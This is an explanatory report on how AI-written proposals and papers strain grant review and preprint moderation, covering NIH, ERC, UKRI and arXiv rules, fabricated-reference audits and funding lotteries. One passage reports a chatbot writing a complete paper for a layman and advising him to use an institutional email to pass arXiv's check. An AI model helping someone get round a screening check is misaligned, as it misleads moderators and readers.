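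Suppose the journal runs the unread papers through an AI screen that passes three quarters of the good ones and a fifth of the bad ones. Rejection becomes stronger evidence against a paper, so the two figures drop to 18% and 5%, and the gap between the groups shrinks from 27 points to 13. In a field where good papers are common, screening widens the gap instead. If 90% of papers from famous departments and 70% of the others are good, the gap among rejected papers grows from 23 points to 33.

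## Grants: what should funders judge when anyone can write a strong proposal?

Unlike a journal reviewer, a grant reviewer who distrusts the prose has no finished research to examine. The proposal must show both that the idea is good and that the applicant could carry it out. Funders now receive many more proposals than they did in 2022. If AI has made weak proposals look like strong ones, funders need to change how they choose between them.

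### AI use and success at two US funders

Most funders keep rejected proposals confidential, so researchers can usually study only the winners. For *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) obtained every proposal with a start date from 2021 to 2025 that two large US research universities had sent to NIH and the National Science Foundation (NSF), about 4,100 to NIH and 1,600 to NSF. They added the public abstracts of all awards from those years, 74,000 at NIH and 57,000 at NSF.

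They estimated what share of each abstract's sentences a language model had altered, using much the same method as Kusumegi and colleagues. AI use rose sharply from 2023. Abstracts fell into two groups, one with almost no detectable AI use and one centred on 10–15% of sentences altered. The results were similar when they repeated the analysis with Claude, Gemini and Llama in place of GPT-3.5.

The researchers also measured how distinctive each project was. They converted abstracts into lists of numbers that are similar for similar topics, then calculated each abstract's average distance from the abstracts of all projects the same agency had funded in the previous year. The table compares abstracts at the 75th percentile of AI use with those at the 25th.

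| Difference between high and low AI use | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of awards, in percentile points | −4 | −5 |
| Chance of winning funding | +4 percentage points | no significant difference |
| Papers in the first one or two years of the grant | +5% | no significant difference |

The extra papers at NIH were not among the most highly cited in their fields.

The projects themselves seem to have been closer to what the agency had recently funded. AI tends to make wording more uniform, which could have made the projects look more alike than they were, but when the researchers had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, the abstracts' distinctiveness scores hardly changed.

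#### Comparing investigators with themselves

Investigators differ in ways that affect both how much they use AI and how often they win grants. Suppose Dr Adams rarely uses AI and wins 30% of the time, Dr Brown uses it heavily and wins 15% of the time, and AI doesn't affect either one's success rate. Comparing the two would make AI look harmful. Qian and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing proposals by the same investigator, after adjusting for field, year and the amount of money involved.

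This comparison can still mislead if people use AI mainly for one kind of project. Dr Adams might write a risky new proposal herself and have a model draft the continuation of a project that is going well. With or without AI, the continuation would resemble recently funded work, have a better chance of being funded and soon lead to papers. Qian and colleagues raise this possibility and don't claim that AI caused any of the differences. Two universities also can't represent the whole country.

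The results don't show whether proposals have become less informative. Testing that would require comparing how well reviewers' scores predicted the success of projects before and after language models. But if AI had helped many weak projects at NIH pass as strong ones, we might expect the awards with more AI use to produce fewer papers, and they produced 5% more. This is only mildly reassuring, because investigators who use AI to write proposals probably use it to write papers too, so the increase could reflect faster writing rather than better research.

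Nobody knows why the two agencies differ. NIH reviewers may prefer safe projects that lead to several papers, and AI may help applicants match that preference, but Qian and colleagues call this speculative. Differences in subject matter don't seem to explain the gap, since the agencies' results still differed among biomedical and clinical grants alone.

### More proposals, and scores closer together

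The most widely quoted figures on application numbers come from data that Geraint Rees, of University College London, and James Wilsdon, who directs the Research on Research Institute, collected from 12 funders for an article in *Nature*. The institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* reports that applications rose 17% between 2022 and 2024 and 57% between 2022 and 2025. The increase ranged from 14% for British Academy postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

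Rees and Wilsdon think AI explains a significant part of this, but accept that they can't yet say how much. The wide range suggests that other things matter too, since applicants to both fellowships had access to the same models. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reported that applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder, had risen by more than 80% in seven years.

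Proposals also seem to be getting harder to tell apart. *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* reports that about 20% of applications for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships used to score below the 70% quality threshold, but only about 5% do now. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026), Rees calls this "quality compression", meaning that the worst proposals have improved while the best have not.

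Reviewers were not very consistent to begin with. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, analysed 2,267 proposals from four UKRI funding calls in 2023. Two reviewers' scores for the same proposal had an average correlation of only 0.24. If reviewers agree only insofar as they both detect a project's quality, then

agreement = variation due to quality / (variation due to quality + variation due to the reviewer).

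An agreement of 0.24 means that quality accounts for 24% of the variation in scores and the reviewer's own taste, mood and mistakes for the other 76%. Now suppose that AI makes good and mediocre projects read so similarly that quality moves the scores half as much as before. The variation due to quality falls to a quarter of what it was, and agreement falls to

0.06 / (0.06 + 0.76) ≈ 0.07.

Nobody has measured such a fall, but the calculation shows how quickly a weak signal can disappear, even if the projects vary as much as before.

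### The European Research Council's surge

The European Research Council (ERC) received 7,710 applications for its 2027 Starting Grants for early-career researchers, up from 4,807 the year before, according to Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026), which summarises a *Nature* news report. Up to 373 grants are available, enough for about 4.8% of applicants.

EU-Büro's *Results of the ERC Starting Grant Call 2026* gives success rates of 8.8% for the 2026 grants and 12.2% for the year before. Demand does not explain all of the drop. The ERC awarded 421 grants in the 2026 round, and if it had awarded only 373, the success rate would have been 7.8%.

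AI may have contributed to the 60% rise in applications, but a change in the ERC's eligibility rules could account for all of it. Researchers used to be eligible between two and seven years after their PhD, and the new limit is ten years with no minimum wait. This doubles the period from five years to ten. If people in the added years had applied as often as everyone else, applications would have doubled even without AI.

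However, applications were already growing quickly under the old rules. ERC's *Starting Grants 2026 applications* (2025) reports that they rose by 22.4% for the 2026 grants, after a 13% rise the year before. Another 22.4% rise would have added 1,077 applications, or 37% of the actual increase.

Applications for the ERC's other grants suggest that this growth might not have continued. Applications for Consolidator Grants, which go to researchers a few years further into their careers, fell by 2% in the call that closed in January 2026, before that scheme's window also widened (Horizon Europe Ukraine, *EUR 673 million is allocated to finance ERC Consolidator Grants 2026*). Applications for Advanced Grants, which go to established researchers, rose by just 3.9% in the call that closed in August (ERC, 2026). Both schemes had grown by about a third the year before. AI may well have contributed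 to that earlier growth, but the wider window better explains most of the latest jump in Starting Grant applications. More people also applied from outside the European Union.

### Limits on applying

The ERC (2026) announced the wider window on 16 April, along with stricter rules on reapplying. ERC panels judge proposals in two stages, and proposals that fail the first stage get a B, or a C if they are worse. Under the new rules, anyone with a C from 2024 to 2026, or a B from 2025 or 2026, would have had to sit out all the main 2027 competitions. According to Science|Business, panels that had once assessed 50 to 150 proposals were receiving more than 250.

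More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest, objecting in part that the rules were retroactive. The threat of a two-year ban for an unsuccessful application might deter people from submitting half-formed ideas, but those who applied in 2024 had no way of anticipating the ban, so it could only penalize them.

On 29 April the ERC (2026) restored the old limits for Starting, Consolidator and Advanced Grants, which exclude people who received a C in either of the last two years or a B in the last year. It kept wider restrictions for Synergy Grants, which fund teams, and left the 2028 rules undecided. It still went ahead with the change that let more people apply.

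The protesters suggested shorter proposals for the first stage. Panels would spend less time on each one, but shorter proposals are also easier to write, so funders might receive more of them.

Limits on resubmission are harder to defend because reviewers disagree so much. Some good proposals will fail through bad luck, and a ban prolongs the effects. One critic of a similar rule at the UK's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) warned that it would "create single points of failure" in research careers, according to Times Higher Education's *Beware ‘one strike and you’re out’ submission rule, UKRI warned*.

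#### NIH's ban and its cap

In notice NOT-OD-25-132, NIH (2025) set two rules for applications due from 25 September 2025. First, NIH will not treat an application as the applicant's own idea if AI substantially developed any section of it. If NIH discovers this after making an award, it may refer the case for a misconduct investigation, disallow costs or end the grant. Second, each principal investigator (the person who leads a project) may submit at most six applications per calendar year, with exceptions for training and conference grants.

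NIH says AI has enabled some investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. It can enforce its cap on applications by counting them, but enforcing its ban requires recognising AI-developed text, and it plans to use detection software for this. Rees and Wilsdon consider such bans unenforceable because detectors produce so many false positives. It's also unclear how much AI help counts as "substantially developed". Applicants have a reason to test that limit, because the NIH proposals with more AI use did better in the sample Qian and colleagues studied, though most of those proposals were written before the rule.

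The cap will do little to reduce the total number of applications, because NIH expects it to affect relatively few people. If every investigator who used to send one a year now sends two, the total doubles without anyone coming near the limit.

Besides saving reviewers' time, a tighter cap would help funders learn which ideas applicants think are best. An investigator limited to one proposal can't send a weak idea without giving up the chance to send a better one, however little effort the writing took. AI can't remove this tradeoff because it doesn't create more places in the competition. The ERC's 2027 rules allow each applicant only one proposal in most cases, but they don't stop more people from applying.

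#### Limits on institutions

UKRI (2026) introduced eight measures from October, partly in response to AI and partly to help cut processing times by at least half by 2031. It will more often limit how many applications a person or institution may submit (demand management) and have applicants assess one another's proposals (distributed peer review). It will interview applicants for higher-risk awards, fund larger and longer projects in some areas, and give its programme directors more freedom in how they assess each competition. It will also trial having staff reject some proposals before review, weighting several criteria, and AI-assisted assessment.

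UKRI usually manages demand by limiting applications from each institution (Salmon, 2026, *The challenges of grant assessment reform*). One recent competition based each university's limit on its number of research staff, and another let each university lead only one application. A university with 30 interested researchers and one place has to run its own competition first.

Salmon cites an earlier UKRI review that identified two hazards in having universities screen applicants. Universities take on much of the work that the funder avoids, and they may be worse at it or more biased. An internal committee knows the applicants personally, which may help it spot a proposal that its supposed author couldn't carry out. But junior staff then have another reason to worry about who their friends are, and a university that wants grant income will tend to put forward people who have won grants before.

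#### Reviewers who are also applicants

In distributed peer review, applicants review each other's proposals, so the number of reviewers grows with the number of applicants, though the method doesn't reduce the number of proposals. If each applicant reviews six proposals, every proposal gets six reviews, whether 600 people apply or 1,200. UKRI describes trials by two of its research councils as promising.

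The scheme also adds work to each application. Someone who can produce a proposal in an hour still has to spend perhaps a day or two reviewing other people's, which may deter applicants with little chance of winning. This deterrent disappears if they have a model write the reviews too.

Applicants also have a motive to mark down good rivals. A funder can reduce this motive by dividing applicants into groups and having each group review another group's proposals, so that nobody scores a direct competitor.

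### Letting AI do the first reading

Thelwall and colleagues tested whether AI could take over some of the reviewing. UKRI gave them the 2,267 proposals inside a secure system with no internet connection, so they could only use models they could download and run there. They tried six models from three families, and Google's Gemma 3 27B performed best. Each model scored a proposal several times with slightly different instructions, and the researchers averaged the scores.

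All the models gave higher scores than human reviewers did and spread them less, so the researchers compared rankings instead.

| Rank correlation | With one reviewer | With one panel member |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Another person in the same role | 0.24 | 0.38 |

The model came fairly close to matching an individual reviewer. Panel members agreed with one another much more, but some of that agreement came from reading the same reviews before scoring.

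Low agreement among reviewers makes the model look worse than it is. If reviewers agree only because they detect the same underlying quality, a correlation of 0.24 between reviewers implies that each one's scores correlate with that quality at √0.24 ≈ 0.49. Dividing the model's correlation with reviewers' scores, 0.19, by 0.49 gives an estimated correlation with quality of about 0.39. This calculation treats everything reviewers have in common as quality, including any shared prejudice.

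When Gemma 3 27B had to pick the better of two proposals, its choice matched the reviewers' average 57–61% of the time, where chance would give 50%. But it was given only two sections of each application, with nothing on the team or the budget, and it is far weaker than current models. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) had earlier tested AI on a small set of old Swedish medical proposals. They found that it again did less well than experts, and suggested it might help with screening or breaking ties.

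Whether such a model is good enough depends on how many proposals the funder wants it to reject. Its correlation with the reviewers' average score was 0.26. If scores follow a bell curve, rejecting the half it ranks lowest would eliminate about 32% of the proposals that reviewers would have placed in the top tenth, while rejecting only the lowest tenth would eliminate about 4% of them.

#### A triage that didn't last

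CRANE, a UKRI-supported network of cybersecurity researchers, used AI to reject half of the proposals in one funding competition before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). The article appeared on 25 September, two weeks after UKRI had promised to keep human judgement central to every decision. Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reports that CRANE had agreed by 5 October to redo the whole review.

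The dates match CRANE's *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems*, a call that offered about £580,000 in total and up to £50,000 per project. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that AI decisions might be acceptable for small grants like these, because expert reviewing costs too much relative to the money awarded. If this was the call, academics were not persuaded that AI decisions were acceptable even for grants this small.

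Thelwall and colleagues describe a more cautious procedure at the Spanish foundation "la Caixa". AI identifies proposals that are unlikely to succeed, and people quickly check them before the foundation rejects them. This saves less time, but somebody is responsible for each rejection. UKRI's own trial will start by comparing what AI would have concluded about past applications with what panels decided. This is a useful test of how well AI matches panels' decisions, but it won't show whether the panels chose well.

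Once applicants know that a model reads their proposals first, they can revise their drafts using a similar model until the score goes up. Rees worries that if agents both write and review proposals, funding will go to whatever funders rewarded before. Qian and colleagues found that AI-assisted proposals already resemble recent awards, even though people review them.

### Judging the project

However a funder reduces the number of proposals, it still has to decide how to choose which to fund. It can judge the project, judge the applicant, or hold a lottery among proposals that meet a set standard. Most funders consider both the project and the applicant, and AI has revived the argument about how much weight to give each.

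NIH gave more weight to the project when it changed its scoring in 2025. Funders still have good reason to do this, because they are paying for research, and an excellent plan remains excellent even if a model helped write it or thought of it.

But the plan is the part of an application that AI can most easily supply. An agent can read a researcher's papers, the funder's criteria and past winning proposals, then generate both the ideas and the finished document. A panel that considers only the project may face hundreds of competent plans, including some from people who could not carry them out. It needs separate evidence that the team understands its own proposal, which UKRI hopes to get from interviews.

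### Judging the person

Rees and Wilsdon want funders to put less weight on proposals and more on the investigator, the team and their past and current research. They argue that panels with many high-quality proposals will have to choose largely arbitrarily, while a track record is harder to simulate. In Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026), they propose that funders use AI to profile each candidate's publication impact, collaborations, range of methods and career course. Funders could then shortlist people whose record matches their application.

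A past experiment is harder to fake than a plan for a future one. But comparing an application with the applicant's record may not reveal much, because an agent trained on the applicant's papers would write a proposal that fits them. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers posted more preprints after they adopted AI, so a funder that counts papers would partly be rewarding AI use.

#### What narrow winners gained

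The older objection is cumulative advantage, the tendency of early success to bring later success regardless of the later work's merit. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, cite a 2018 study of early-career grants in the Netherlands by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt. The study compared applicants just above and just below the funding line. Their review scores were nearly identical, so luck largely decided who got a grant.

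Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers. Part of the gap arose because the losers applied less often. The study did not find that the winners received more because their first grant had enabled better research, so having won a grant seems to have helped in itself.

Small differences in how often people apply and how often they succeed are enough to produce a gap like this. If winners enter four more competitions and have a 20% chance in each, they win 0.8 grants on average. If losers enter three and have a 13% chance in each, they win about 0.4. Persuading panels to ignore past grants would therefore close only part of the gap. Losers would also have to keep applying, and limits on resubmission make that harder.

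The study covers one country and one kind of grant, and it measures money rather than research. Rees and Wilsdon could reply that panels should judge people's discoveries rather than the funding they won. That would help, but discoveries often require money too. Rees and Wilsdon recognise the danger and suggest safeguards such as setting aside funds for some groups.

#### Paying people to get ready

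Trattner and LaRosa of the University of Bergen think reserved funds can't solve the whole problem, because a researcher still has to build the record that panels reward. They imagine someone who wants to study how AI-driven news systems serve speakers of a small language. She has no dataset, no accepted measure of success and no partner among news organisations. A rival who studies English-language news has all of these, so a panel can reasonably call his project more feasible. If panels keep choosing projects like his, nobody will collect the data for the small language.

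They propose limited preparation grants, which funders would judge by how much uncertainty the work would resolve. In the Bergen example, such a grant might pay for a pilot dataset that would show whether a full study was possible. They also want universities to support questions that aren't yet ready for a competition, and to be accountable for the resulting research.

This gives newcomers a way to produce evidence other than prose, but Trattner and LaRosa report no trial of it. Someone also still has to choose who gets the preparation grants. Applicants would write proposals for those too, and because the grants are small, reviewing the proposals thoroughly could turn out not to be worthwhile.

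### Drawing lots

In a partial lottery, reviewers decide which proposals are good enough and the funder chooses among those at random. Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall suggested a version of this before AI, as LSE's *Fundable but not funded* (2016) explains. In 2022 the British Academy and NERC planned to award some grants this way to counter bias towards established names, according to Equality by Lot (2022). *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* argues that scores for the Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships are now so close together that funding decisions already resemble a draw.

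There is little evidence from actual grant lotteries. In 2016, LSE noted that little was known about whether alternatives to peer review would do better, and the recent case for lotteries is based on reasoning about scores, not comparisons of the resulting research. But the level of agreement among UKRI reviewers allows a rough estimate of what funders would lose by using a lottery.

Suppose a funder can support one proposal in 20, three reviewers score each proposal, and both project quality and reviewers' errors follow bell curves. The table gives the average quality of the funded projects, in standard deviations above the average application. The right-hand column assumes that AI has made quality harder to judge.

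| How the funder chooses | Reviewers agree at 0.24 | Reviewers agree at 0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the top 5% by score | 1.44 | 0.90 |
| Draws from the top 10% | 1.22 | 0.77 |
| Draws from the top 20% | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Draws from all but the bottom 5% | 0.08 | 0.05 |

In this model, following the scores always does better than drawing lots, because even noisy scores contain some information. Drawing lots among the top tenth loses about 15% of the benefit of reviewing in both columns. That loss may be acceptable if it spares panels days of argument over tiny differences, or if panels tend to settle those arguments by reputation.

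The last row shows the problem with holding a lottery among all proposals that meet a fixed quality standard. The Marie Skłodowska-Curie threshold now excludes only about 5% of applicants, so a lottery among the rest would ignore almost everything the reviewers had learned. A lottery works only if the funder limits it to a set share of proposals, such as the best tenth, however many meet the standard.

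Drawing lots also doesn't reduce demand and could increase it. An applicant with 40 passable proposals would have 40 chances to win, so a funder would also need a strict cap on applications per person. Thelwall and colleagues mention using AI scores in place of a random draw. In their data, this would have been slightly better than chance, but applicants can learn to write proposals that a model scores highly, which wouldn't help them in a random draw.

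A random draw helps researchers study funding because its winners and losers differ only by luck. A funder that follows both groups can measure what its money achieves, much as Bol and his co-authors did with applicants near the funding line. Their result also raises the concern that later panels might treat a grant won in a draw as a sign of merit. Unless panels discount such grants, a lottery will distribute first grants more evenly but won't reduce the later advantage of having won one.

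## Publishing: should submissions be limited, or should papers count for less?

A funder has a fixed sum to award, so more proposals can't lead to more grants. Preprint servers and online journals, by contrast, can hold as many papers as researchers write, but somebody has to read them first.

Suppose a paper takes 200 hours to write, and three reviewers spend 5 hours each on it. An author who spends 1,000 hours a year on writing can submit five papers, which take 75 hours to review. If AI cuts the writing to 20 hours per paper and reviewing takes as long as before, she can submit 50 papers a year, which take 750 hours to review.

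These figures leave out time spent on research. If each paper also takes 600 hours of experiments, AI cuts the author's total from 800 hours to 620, and reviewing time per hour of the author's work rises only from 0.019 to 0.024 hours. The burden on readers therefore grows most for papers that are mostly writing, such as literature reviews and opinion pieces.

### What researchers do with the time they save

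In *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026) argue that AI may leave researchers less time to do each study well, even if it saves time without adding errors. Many researchers hope instead that AI will free up time for each study by taking over their chores. The paper adapts a model from ecology in which time is the scarce resource for an animal looking for food.

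A researcher in the model first spends a fixed time *s* finding out how valuable a project is. She then drops it or develops it. Developing it takes a fixed time *a* for required work, such as making figures and formatting the manuscript. She can add as much discretionary time *b* as she likes for further experiments, deeper analysis or better prose. The more time she adds, the larger the share of the project's value she obtains, but each extra month gains her less than the one before. She tries to maximise

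average value obtained per project / average time spent per project,

where the averages include the projects she drops. The best rate she can achieve is what her time is worth. She improves a paper until another month on it would bring in less than that rate, and then moves on. She drops any project that could not repay its development time at the same rate.

Duede and colleagues prove their results without numbers, but an example shows how large the effects could be. Suppose project values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, discovery takes two months and required work takes one. Suppose also that *b* months of discretionary work obtain *b* / (1 + *b*) of a project's value, so one month obtains half and three months obtain three quarters. The researcher's best choices are then as follows.

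| | Least valuable project she develops | Share obtained of a project worth 80 | Papers per year | Value per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 30 | 69% | 2.1 | 7.5 |
| AI halves discovery time | 41 | 64% | 2.8 | 10.2 |
| AI cuts required work by three quarters | 20 | 67% | 2.8 | 8.7 |
| AI doubles the speed of discretionary work | 27 | 76% | 2.4 | 9.2 |

A researcher becomes more selective when AI helps her find projects, because she can replace a mediocre one sooner. If AI instead helps her write up projects, she becomes less selective, because even a weak one takes little time to publish. In both cases her time is worth more, so she stops improving each paper sooner. Her output rises to 2.8 papers a year either way, so an editor can't tell from the number of submissions whether researchers are choosing better or worse projects.

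Duede and colleagues conclude that AI will push researchers to "do more, less well", but they also prove an exception, shown in the last row. If AI mainly speeds up discretionary work, papers become more thorough. They count polishing prose as discretionary, and language models do a lot of it.

Less thorough papers can also produce more science in total, since the value produced per month rises in every row. But the model leaves out the time other people spend reading the papers. It also assumes researchers benefit in proportion to the scientific value of their work. A researcher whose university just counts papers gets as much credit for a rough one as for a thorough one, so she has little reason to go beyond what reviewers will accept.

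### Four new rules at arXiv

Volunteer moderators check papers before arXiv posts them and reject those that fall below scholarly standards, but they don't conduct peer review. Between October 2025 and October 2026, arXiv tightened its rules four times.

arXiv's limits began with papers that take little work besides writing. *Attention Authors* (2025) announced that review articles and position papers in computer science would have to pass peer review at a journal or conference before being submitted to arXiv. HKUST Library's *GenAI & LLMs in Scholarly Publications* quotes arXiv's explanation that AI had made papers easy to write, "especially papers not introducing new research results". 404 Media reported that many of the reviews arXiv received were "little more than annotated bibliographies". Some of these papers may have moved elsewhere, since the Stanford Digital Repository responded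 by inviting Stanford authors to post theirs there.

The second rule, from 21 January 2026, requires first-time submitters to get an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, according to Library Learning Space (2026). Previously, an email address from a university or research institute was enough. Ralph Wijers, who chairs arXiv's editorial council, said the aim was mostly to discourage "very junior, unskilled people" from sending in rubbish. The old check was weak. Data & Society describes a young man who asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. The chatbot produced a complete paper and advised him to register with an institutional email address.

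Endorsement is easiest for people who already have connections. In mathematics, an author can still get it automatically with an institutional address and an earlier paper that a co-author submitted, as *Math Endorsement* explains. A student who has published with her supervisor meets that condition, but an amateur with a correct proof has to find an established mathematician to vouch for her.

In May 2026, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI output they haven't checked. Authors may still use AI. The ban requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026). Such evidence includes references to papers that don't exist and a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real results. One offence is enough, but The Next Web reports that a section chair must confirm the ban and authors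 can appeal. After the ban, arXiv may accept only peer-reviewed work from some authors, typically until they have submitted three such papers.

The fourth rule caps submissions. Since 1 October 2026, each person may submit at most two new papers per calendar month, including any that are rejected. Each person may also have at most three under consideration at once, a limit that dates from 2024, according to a summary by theHigherGeometer (2026). Moderators used to restrict unusually prolific submitters at their own discretion. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there was once an obvious practical limit to how many papers one person could write. AI has put that practical limit in doubt, and arXiv describes the cap as a stopgap while it improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

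arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The last batch generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors send many low-quality papers, and that other people's work can wait days or weeks as a result.

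Submissions rose again in the first month of the cap, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). They might have risen further without it, and one month is too short to judge its effect. But a cap can't reduce the total much if most papers come from people within the limit. Suppose that 1,000 papers come from 800 people who send one each, 50 who send two and 20 who send five. The cap blocks 60 papers, or 6%. Submissions that double in two years grow by about 3% a month, so about two months of growth would cancel the reduction.

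### Fabricated references

Invented references are the clearest evidence that an author hasn't checked a model's output, and two large audits found a steep rise in them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched databases for the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some titles had never matched anything, because of misprints or obscure sources, so the researchers counted only the increase:

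fabricated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before language models.

By August 2025, fabricated references made up 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles. If those trends lasted to the end of the year, the four collections gained about 147,000 of them in 2025.

The other audit, by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, appeared as a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. It covered 97.1 million references in PubMed Central and found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from 1 in 2,828 in 2023 to 1 in 458 in 2025 and 1 in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). Topaz and colleagues note that more activity by paper mills, businesses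 that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts, may also have contributed to the rise.

The two audits' totals differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references in PubMed Central for August 2025 alone, twice what Topaz's team found in just over three years. Topaz's team examined individual references, starting from the identifier each one gave, and filtered out doubtful cases, so they probably missed many fabricated references that had no usable identifier. The larger estimate comes from a change in a rate, so it could include some real but obscure sources if authors now cite more of them. In both audits, the sharpest rise begins around mid-2024, so the trend is more certain than the total.

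A strict ban on fabricated references would catch many authors whose references are mostly real. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references match nothing rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half match nothing rose by only 0.1. A ban would also fall heavily on newcomers. Zhao and colleagues found that senior authors on arXiv papers with fabricated references had 62% fewer earlier publications than senior authors on similar papers. The fabricated references that named real researchers tended to name prominent ones, who had 69% more publications than those credited in real references.

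Existing checks catch few of these errors. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of fabricated references submitted to arXiv get past moderation. In a set of bioRxiv preprints, 85% of the fabricated references remained in the published journal versions. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected.

Better reference checks would help, but they would mostly catch careless authors. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and found that accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three of them agreed on a reference. An author can therefore get a mostly accurate list by asking several models and keeping the references they agree on, but an accurate list doesn't show that the author read the papers or that the research is sound.

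### Caps, fees and penalties compared

Each way of limiting submissions makes something different costly, so each excludes different people.

| Measure | What becomes costly | Who may be shut out | How people can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap | A third paper in one month | People who finish several papers at once | Co-authors take turns to submit |
| Fee | Every submission | Authors with no grant or employer to pay | Paper mills pass the fee on to customers |
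| Duty to review | Every submission, in hours | Authors with little free time | A model writes the reviews |
| Ban | Unchecked AI output | Newcomers who make a careless mistake | Authors check the references but not the research |

#### Caps

A tight cap could improve papers. Suppose the researcher in the example for whom AI has cut required work by three quarters may publish only 2.1 papers a year, as many as she did before AI. She does best to drop every project worth less than 38 and do the rest more thoroughly, obtaining 72% of the value of a project worth 80 instead of the 67% she would obtain without the cap. The total value she produces per month falls by less than 4%, because the papers she gives up are her weakest. Reviewers also have a quarter fewer papers to read.

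arXiv's cap allows 24 papers a year, so most researchers never have to make this choice. Even prolific groups can avoid it, because the cap applies to the person who submits a paper and not to its other authors. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to have different members submit. Avasthi (2026), a supporter of preprints, points out that a paper mill can do the same. In her view, the cap mostly affects honest people, such as a laboratory that finishes three papers after two years of work or a student posting the chapters of a thesis. Since rejected papers count, a moderator's mistake also costs the author half of her monthly allowance.

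Avasthi would prefer arXiv to act only against the small group that causes the trouble. This would be fairer, but the moderators who used to identify that group are short of time, whereas a uniform cap takes almost no judgement to enforce.

She also objects that preprints are meant for small, unfinished results. A negative result or a single figure with its data may help another laboratory months before a full paper would. arXiv asks for complete, polished work, as journals already do. It's hard to serve both purposes with one queue in which a person checks every item.

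#### Fees

A submission fee can deter weak papers even though every author pays the same amount. Suppose a journal charges $100 and acceptance is worth $2,000 to an author. If the journal accepts 20% of good papers and 2% of weak ones, submitting a good paper is worth $400 on average before the fee, and submitting a weak one is worth $40. Because $40 is less than the fee, an author with a weak paper doesn't submit it.

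The fee works here because reviewers can tell the papers apart. It would work much less well on a preprint server, where moderators don't judge whether the results are right. It also fails when publication is worth a lot. If acceptance brings a promotion worth $10,000, submitting even a weak paper is worth $200 on average, so its author pays the fee. Raising the fee to $250 would deter weak papers again, but $250 may be a week's salary for one researcher and a minor expense on another's grant.

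Asking authors for reviewing time instead of a fee avoids the problem that some can afford a fee more easily than others. ACL Rolling Review's *Announcement for authors and reviewers submitting to January ARR* (2025) requires every author on a computational linguistics paper to register as a reviewer or for a more senior reviewing role. Otherwise, the organisers reject the paper without review. Reviewers who don't deliver on time may lose access to the reviews of their own papers. A stricter version would require three reviews for every paper submitted. The author with 50 papers a year would then have to do 750 hours of reviewing, as much as her own papers require, which would probably persuade her to write fewer. But an overworked author may hand the reviews to a model, and beginners don't always make good reviewers.

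#### Bans

Research integrity experts welcomed arXiv's ban but doubted that anyone could police it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). A rarely enforced ban can still deter people who have a lot to lose. Suppose that checking the references takes two hours and that a year's ban would do an author as much harm as losing 200 hours of work. Checking is then worthwhile if her chance of getting caught is above 1%. A paper mill that can switch to another submitter might lose only four hours of work, so checking would be worthwhile only if its chance of getting caught were above 50%. The ban therefore has more effect on people who plan to keep publishing under their own names than on the businesses behind the worst papers.

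Enforcement also needs constant updating. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that tools for detecting AI output don't stay useful for long, because the models change and users adapt to arXiv's measures.

### The case against counting papers

All of these measures leave authors with the same reasons to publish. Belshaw (2026), in *What we talk about when we talk about LLM-assisted journal articles*, makes this criticism of an editorial in the education journal *Learning, Media and Technology*. The journal's editors, who include Ben Williamson, received about 300 manuscripts a year five years ago and 1,300 last year, and they expect more than 2,000 in 2026. If the first look at a manuscript takes half an hour, the editors would spend more than 1,000 hours on first looks in 2026, up from about 150 five years ago.

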